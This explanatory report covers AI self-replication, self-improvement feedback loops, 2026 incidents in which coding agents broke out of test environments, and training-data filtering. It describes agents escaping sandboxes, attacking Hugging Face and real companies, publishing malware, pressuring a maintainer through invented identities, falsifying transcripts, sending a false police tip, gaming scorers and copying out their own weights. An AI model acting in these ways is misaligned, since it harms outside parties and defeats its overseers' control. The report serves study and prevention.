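In the earlier worm example, each infected machine infected 2.4 others. If only one vulnerable machine in a hundred could run the model, that figure would fall to 0.024, and the outbreak would end almost immediately unless the agent could pick out suitable machines before attacking. Ordinary malware doesn't have this limitation. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who wasn't involved in the study, said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Palisade's demonstration was probably the first of its kind, but that malware has been copying itself for decades.

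An AI model can adapt to each machine, unlike a fixed program, which partly makes up for the model's large size. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm that its creators released into an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but the active copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. If each attempt has a 6% chance of working, 50 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower because copies of the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

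### What a population of copies would need

A few stray copies of an AI would be a nuisance, but a large population that supports itself is a more serious worry. METR described this in 2024 as "rogue replication", and Air and colleagues summarise its requirements as acquiring resources and evading shutdown.

A GPU able to run Qwen3.6-27B, one of the small models in Palisade's test, rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Ten thousand copies would need to earn between $88 million and $175 million a year to keep running, and more to grow in number.

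They probably could not earn that through honest work. A customer who wants Qwen to write code can rent the same GPU and run the same model, so a rogue copy could charge little more than its own running costs. Fraud and extortion pay better, but they give investigators a reason to look for the copies. A proprietary model might have less competition, but it would first have to steal its own parameters, and it might need far more hardware than one GPU.

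Evading shutdown is harder to quantify. Cloud companies could check who rents their larger machines, but the copies would need only one careless provider or a person willing to rent on their behalf. Installing a copy also leaves traces. Qwen3.5's parameters take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection, and a GPU that suddenly starts running at full power is conspicuous. But transfers like this are routine at companies that work with AI. Each replication in Palisade's experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant, as cited by Air and colleagues.

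Even a population of copies that survived might not do catastrophic harm, because it might spend everything it earned on renting servers. The copies become much more dangerous if they can do something valuable or destructive that people with the same model can't already do, but replication alone doesn't give them that ability. Replication does make mistakes harder to correct, because a developer can shut down a faulty model on its own servers but not on thousands of other people's.

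Developers have become less strict about replication even as models have scored higher on tests of it. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision made it a checkpoint that did not require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that does not hold up releases. These changes would be reasonable if replication mattered only alongside other dangerous abilities, but they are harder to justify for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

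### Whether a model would try

In all of Palisade's runs, people told the model to replicate. The most immediate risk is therefore that a criminal or a government will release a self-replicating agent on purpose. To escape on its own initiative, a model would also need a reason.

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had not seen a model spontaneously try to copy itself in its tests. Other researchers have set up conditions that provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

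An agent might also copy itself in the course of ordinary work. One test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* puts an agent in charge of an AI service with a varying workload, so starting more copies is a sensible response. In another test, an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of the service to free up resources. An agent trained to overcome obstacles might treat that process as a fault to work around, even if it had no wish to survive. In a separate study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under such operational pressures when they had access to a cluster of machines.

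### The self-improvement loop

A model can improve AI without copying itself, while staying on its developer's machines and doing work its developer wants. The danger is that a series of rapid improvements would leave less time to discover that a model was unsafe and act on it before the next one replaced it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. But AI can speed up AI research long before it does all of it, through a loop with four parts:

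1. A model helps researchers find better ways to train models.
2. Those methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability.
3. With the same chips, the developer can now train a more capable model.
4. The new model gives the researchers more help than the last one did.

Fully automating AI research might not lead to the explosion that Good expected, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Better methods may become harder to find, or the loop may run short of something that AI can't supply. An AI could then do all the research by itself and still make slower progress every year.

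### When the loop sustains itself

The loop sustains an acceleration if each gain in ability leads to a further gain that is larger than itself, with no extra chips or staff. To find out whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

loop strength = (efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per point of ability) × (points of ability gained per unit of efficiency)

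They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the first quantity at 1 because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. This means a 1% increase in effort eventually makes methods about 1% more efficient. They put the third at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The middle quantity is the one nobody knows well. A rough estimate from Anthropic's reports puts it at 9% per point. Suppose a new idea raises a model's score by one point. Research effort rises by 9%, efficiency follows by 9%, and the score gains another 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585 points. That gain produces a smaller one in turn:

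1 + 0.585 + 0.342 + 0.200 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.4 points

The feedback more than doubles the value of the original idea, then dies away. If each point were worth 20% more research effort instead, every round would be 1.3 times as large as the one before:

1 + 1.3 + 1.69 + 2.197 + …

The first ten terms add up to about 43 points, and the sum grows without limit. The dividing line is at 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, where every round adds the same amount and progress is steady. Below that line, progress continues because developers keep adding chips and researchers from outside the loop, but AI's own contribution is too weak to keep speeding it up without them.

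A diverging series becomes noticeable sooner when each round is shorter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the length of a round as a separate quantity from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of further progress. In the example, the ten terms span nine rounds. If each round required a new model that took six months to train and put to use, the nine rounds would take four and a half years. At one month a round, they would take nine months.

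### How much research AI already does

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people interpret it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by the company's own figures, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software, and engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

An eightfold increase in code can speed up research by much less than eight times, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes up half of a research project and becomes eight times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 56% of the original time, so research is only 1.8 times faster. Models can also write longer programs than a person would for the same job, so more lines of code don't always mean more work was done.

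Tests of particular skills give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. People were often expected to remain essential because of their judgement about what to try, so even this modest lead is significant, though the comparison is again Anthropic's own. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power devoted to running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much the company values the models' help, but it doesn't measure what the company gained from them.

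### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues derived their 9% figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed that the benefit was close to zero in February 2025, when Claude's coding agent first appeared. Models had since gained 16 points on the index, and a 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four. To reach the 15% threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

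The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and research also depends on experiments, which don't run faster when programmers work faster. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point.

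The feedback therefore looks too weak, but this conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each point would have brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold annual gain when every stage of training is included. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase implies that research effort is now growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold.

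The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for reaching a conclusion. Its most useful finding may be that the middle quantity appears to be growing. If it is, a loop that is too weak on average over two years could still cross the threshold without a dramatic breakthrough.

### What could stall it

The self-improvement loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen because AI is likely to be best at improving the parts of the process where a computer can check the result quickly, and some of those parts can't get much better. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

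Computing power is another limit. There is evidence that many recent improvements in training methods work well only in very large training runs, so a developer with better methods but no additional chips might not benefit from them. Developers also need chips to find better methods, because even if a model can quickly think of many promising changes, they still have to be tested. By one estimate, final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

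The loop might also produce systems that are excellent at improving benchmark scores but much less capable elsewhere. Programming and mathematics provide quicker, clearer feedback than running a company or treating patients. Such a narrow acceleration would do less for the economy, but it would do little to reduce the risk of break-ins, which also depend on programming skill.

Forecasts vary on how soon AI might improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that a key measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Clark's estimate is compatible with these lower ones because an AI could train its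 successor without making the next generation arrive any sooner.

### What each restriction would do

Cutting off internet access would do the most to prevent replication. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't rent a server, reach a vulnerable one or send its parameters anywhere. But the sandbox may leak, and an agent without internet access may still be connected to other machines inside the company. A developer's data centre is an ideal place for copies to spread because it already has the parameters, chips and software, and nobody has to rent servers. To contain replication there, the developer has to restrict internal connections as well.

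Withholding coding ability would also make replication harder, since the older Opus models failed at technical work that programming skill makes easier. This protection would last wherever the model ran. But a person could still write an ordinary worm that carries the model and installs it, so the model would not need to write any code. Neither restriction helps once someone gives internet access to an open-weight model that can code.

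Self-improvement depends more on writing code than on internet access. A laboratory can store the papers, data and software its models need and run the experiments on its own chips, so disconnecting those models from the internet would barely slow their self-improvement. It could have an indirect effect if it made the models less useful to customers, whose payments finance more chips. A company that disconnected only its internal research models would lose none of that income.

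Preventing a model from programming would reduce its help with research much more. It could still suggest ideas, criticise plans and interpret results, but people would have to write and repair the code for every experiment. If that work takes half of a project's time, AI could at most double the project's speed, however good its other contributions. This limit would disappear if the laboratory let a second model do the programming, so the restriction has to cover every model the researchers use.

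An escaped AI that rents hardware and keeps rewriting itself, as Tegmark imagined, would have to both copy itself and improve itself. Scattered GPUs that can each run a small model are a poor substitute for the computing clusters developers use to train large ones, and the copies would have to pay for failed experiments as well as for the hardware they run on. Such an AI would improve faster if it stayed in the laboratory, where people already pay for the chips and ask it to help build the next model.

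## What coding agents did on the live internet in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into several real companies, published malicious software and sent a false tip to the police. Their operators had given them other work, mostly cybersecurity exercises against made-up targets. These incidents are the best evidence yet of what coding models do on a live network, although most of it comes from the organisations that ran the agents.

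The agents got online in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to keep them offline. Anthropic's agents were taking tests that an outside company had connected to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, and other agents used public websites as part of ordinary tasks. A rule against internet access would have been easy to apply in some of these cases and hard in others.

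### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than it does in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

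The agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied their sandboxes with software, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

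The trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting its flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest.

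On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The agents expected Hugging Face to hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked, and by the next day they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents then attacked OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

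None of this could have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so an agent that had worked out its flag days earlier could have passed by submitting it.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. If they are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

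Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part. Only a small share of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board, so this figure describes agents that come across others already engaged in an attack. An agent working alone might behave differently.

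OpenAI could remove confidential details from the investigation's report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclosed any important removal. They did not check OpenAI's account. Their evidence was also imperfect because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent left the first message on the board in May, during training, and later that month a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software service. The leaders handling the crash did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Their staff accidentally wiped it while rebuilding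 the service, and the agents set up a new one on the day the tests resumed. OpenAI has since described the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

OpenAI had chosen "code only" from the four combinations of code and network access set out earlier, but its agents were skilled enough to gain network access as well.

### Tests connected by mistake

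OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth among transcripts that the first review had missed, and it reported the incident in September. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden flag.

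The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records.
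- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed.

Mythos 5 expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and it spent most of the run trying to get one. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The damage was probably small because few other people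 had any reason to install a package by that name.

In July, Anthropic considered it a hopeful sign that the research model chose to stop its attack, because it was the newest of the three models Anthropic had examined by then. But when Anthropic later restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now suspects the original outcome was lucky.

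Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in another misconfigured Irregular exercise, one of its models had exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's name. The model then found and used credentials for operating the site. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. It argues that Anthropic's incidents were a failure in the supply of tests rather than four independent failures of models. A shared supplier explains how these agents got online, but not why some of them continued after recognising that a target was real.

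The number of known incidents is a minimum. The January incident came to light only in August, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins.

### The UK tests with the internet switched on

AISI was running its own exercise that July, with the internet connected on purpose so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

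Most of these actions belonged to one line of activity by Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempt from succeeding.

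The 8% average combines models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs also influenced one another. Mythos 5 left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The ten runs may therefore be only a few independent episodes, and a margin of error that treats the 122 trials as independent would be too narrow.

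These runs are the closest thing to a test of coding ability combined with internet access, but they cover only one of the four cases. AISI reported no matching runs without a connection. Agents in such runs could not act on the live internet unless they broke out, so the useful comparison would be how often they attacked the sandbox. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox in the runs with internet access. Closing the connection might have led agents to direct some of their effort at the sandbox instead, as happened at OpenAI, although this is a guess.

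A test with internet access but no programming tools would be just as informative. Inventing a person and writing messages in their name takes no code, so a model limited to a browser might have attempted much of the deception. It would have had more trouble writing the malicious software that the deception was meant to deliver.

The 8% is also not a rate for released products, because AISI had told the agents to attack something and had removed the usual filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by exceeding its limits. The agents knew which networks they were allowed to attack, but nobody had told them how they could use the open internet. Developers say their products' filters would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production safeguards would have detected the July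 attack as unsafe, and Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is much lower than AISI's, but the total includes runs in which the agent may have had no working internet connection, so the rate among agents that were online could be far higher.

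### Forms, paid data and a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in which its models had misused public websites during internal tests and research. Many of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the organisations affected included the White House, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and their effect minimal, but it has cut off internet access for all its internal tests (see "Limiting the connection to the internet").

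The best-known case required no programming. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

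The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator. A slightly more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The department said it was unacceptable that the company took over two months to detect and report the tip, which was sent on 18 July.

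Other cases in the same disclosure did depend on technical skill. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server behind it and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that agencies normally charge for, using access tokens that the agencies' websites exposed to visitors. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot finish its task as given.

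Some of the more mundane mistakes involved submitting forms. A research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of another form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

In September, OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News calls this the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. That month, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web.

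### Cheating, or a mistake about what was real

Developers have explained the break-ins in two main ways. One explanation is that training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles, so they did the same when a test seemed impossible. A rival explanation is that the models mistook the real internet for part of a simulation, and so treated attacking it as harmless.

Anthropic gave the second explanation in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had reason to think so, because the instructions had said there was no internet and simulated networks often contain realistic details. In its chain of thought, the notes a model writes for itself as it works, Mythos 5 observed that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the computers gave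 the year as 2026.

In September, Anthropic withdrew the strong version of this claim after experimenting on the transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in response to about 1% of them.

A second experiment tested whether the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation controlled its actions. Researchers restarted the model just as it was about to commit to the malicious package, and altered the evidence to make the internet look more real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replies, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. If the model had attacked only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation,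 weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

However, the belief did have some influence. When researchers inserted a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its plan to upload the package, although in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model apparently went ahead only when there was some doubt about whether the target was real. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. These results rely heavily on other AI models to classify the replies, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

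The simulation explanation fits the other cases less well. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. OpenAI's agents knew Hugging Face was an outside service. For the UK runs, AISI wrote in a technical paper quoted by Willison that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

OpenAI prefers the other explanation, reward hacking. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model, it found that training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools, which became more common as the run went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports supporting evidence. After the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible, the model attacked outside systems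 in simulations.

This evidence shows that training on faulty tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused every incident. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in those simulations. The company also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The transcripts contained examples of such reasoning, but these did not become more frequent as training continued.

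Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might learn in training to keep going no matter what, and then dismiss a reason to stop on the grounds that it is in a simulation. Hard or seemingly impossible tasks also triggered many of the incidents. OpenAI's agents had tasks that none of its models had solved, both Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets, and some of AISI's agents had prompts that seemed to rule out a legitimate solution. AISI notes that impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

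### What would have prevented each case

The table compares four possible remedies. "Less code ability" means a model that is noticeably worse at programming, and "correct configuration" means a set-up that worked as its operators intended. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. The other entries are inferences from what the organisations have published.

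| Case | Less code ability | No connection | Correct configuration | Better-trained restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Probably, because they had to find unknown flaws | Yes, if the software service had been offline too | Probably not | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Doubtful, because basic techniques were enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Doubtful, because opening an account was the hard part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
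| Anthropic's research model | Doubtful, because basic techniques were enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it had stopped sooner |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Doubtful, because the flaw was basic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| AISI's July runs | In part: the malicious code, but not the false identities | Yes, unless an agent broke out | In part, because some prompts were faulty | Yes |
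| The university's server | Probably | Yes, but the task needed the site | No | Yes |
| The false police tip | No | Yes | Perhaps, with clearer instructions | Yes |
| The Australian health portal | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Disconnection appears to work every time because the table includes only cases that happened on the live internet, not harm inside a sealed sandbox. The first row also shows that an attempt to keep agents offline can fail, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had already decided to disconnect them.

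Correct configuration would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests with little downside, because those tests never needed the internet. It would have helped much less at AISI, where the internet connection was deliberate.

Calling the break-ins "hacking" overstates the case for limiting models' coding ability. Anthropic's models got in mostly through weak passwords and unprotected services, so a slightly worse programmer might have managed it too. Even Opus 4, from May 2025, could reliably break into the flawed servers in Palisade's tests. A restriction would therefore have to make models considerably worse at programming than Opus 4 to prevent these break-ins. A milder one might still have protected Hugging Face, where the agents needed several previously unknown flaws.

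Almost by definition, a model with enough restraint would have stopped in every case, but nobody can yet train restraint reliably. Anthropic added a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would have done on the real internet.

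## Limiting the ability to code

A developer can limit a model's programming skill by leaving material out of the training data, removing a skill after training, teaching the model to refuse some requests and screening the rest, or reserving a skill for vetted users. The earlier a limit acts, the harder it is to undo, because it shapes the model's parameters and remains in every copy of them. Early limits are also less precise. A chapter on debugging is as useful to people who attack programs as to people who repair them, whereas a request to break into a named company's server leaves much less doubt about its purpose.

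### Leaving material out of training

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to delete the text that would teach it, which researchers call data filtering. The best-known tests deal with biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Some saw all the text, and others saw a version without material related to biological weapons. The filter had up to three steps:

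1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed.
3. The strict version of the filter deleted all the others. In the last stage of training, a milder version had a small classifier check them and restore those that looked harmless.

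Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. It left the models with much less knowledge of the unwanted subjects, and on one type of question they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated skills.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms, since the retraining took 17 hours on two GPUs and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material, because the research data and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make.

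The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself, so internet access can undo part of the filter's effect.

### Filtering single words

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text, because a long news report might contain only one sentence about a disease. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read an unwanted token but was not trained to predict it. A stricter version also replaced the token with a blank marker.

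Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used biology to see whether the filter damaged neighbouring knowledge. To measure the effect, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same result

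For the largest model, the strict token filter caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for a document filter. The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It got slightly worse at biology, and its results in other subjects did not change noticeably. The slowdown was greater for larger models, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

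Filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the strictly filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. It could apparently tell medical questions from others even though it had never learned medicine.

### Whether filtering would work for code

Neither team filtered code, which differs from biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge from a small share of the training text. Their strict filter removed less than a tenth of the documents. Code usually takes up a larger share, and programming is more a general skill than a collection of facts. Removing code could also weaken the model's reasoning.

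Code scattered through manuals and forum posts would be hard to remove cleanly. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. A model could learn some programming the same way. A token filter suits this problem because it can remove the code from a manual and keep the explanation.

Restoring the skill would probably be easier than it was in biology. Good material on biological weapons is scarce, but public code is free and plentiful, and an attacker can use ordinary software tests to check a model's progress. Once a model could write the occasional working program, reinforcement learning could rebuild the rest of the skill, so the developer would have to leave that out as well.

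Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt may work less well for code than for biology. A passage can contain the answer to a biology question, but programming is a skill that a beginner does not gain just by reading a manual. An agent with internet access could still download a finished attack program and run it.

A developer might prefer a narrower filter that removes only text about attacking computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some evidence on what this could achieve. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can write attacks that exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' programs. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that memory helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control.

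A filter might have removed that memory, but OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Deleting published attacks would not remove this ability, because Astra's training data could not have included information about these flaws. Rathi and Radford point out more generally that a classifier looks for text that contains the unwanted knowledge, but other text can build the same ability without containing it. They think filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

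### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning is further training that tries to erase something a model already knows. It needs a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other material. One widely used method, RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = (distance between activations on the forget texts and a random vector) + α × (change in activations on the retain texts)

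The first part scrambles the model's processing of the unwanted subject, and the second preserves everything else. The number α sets the weight of the second part.

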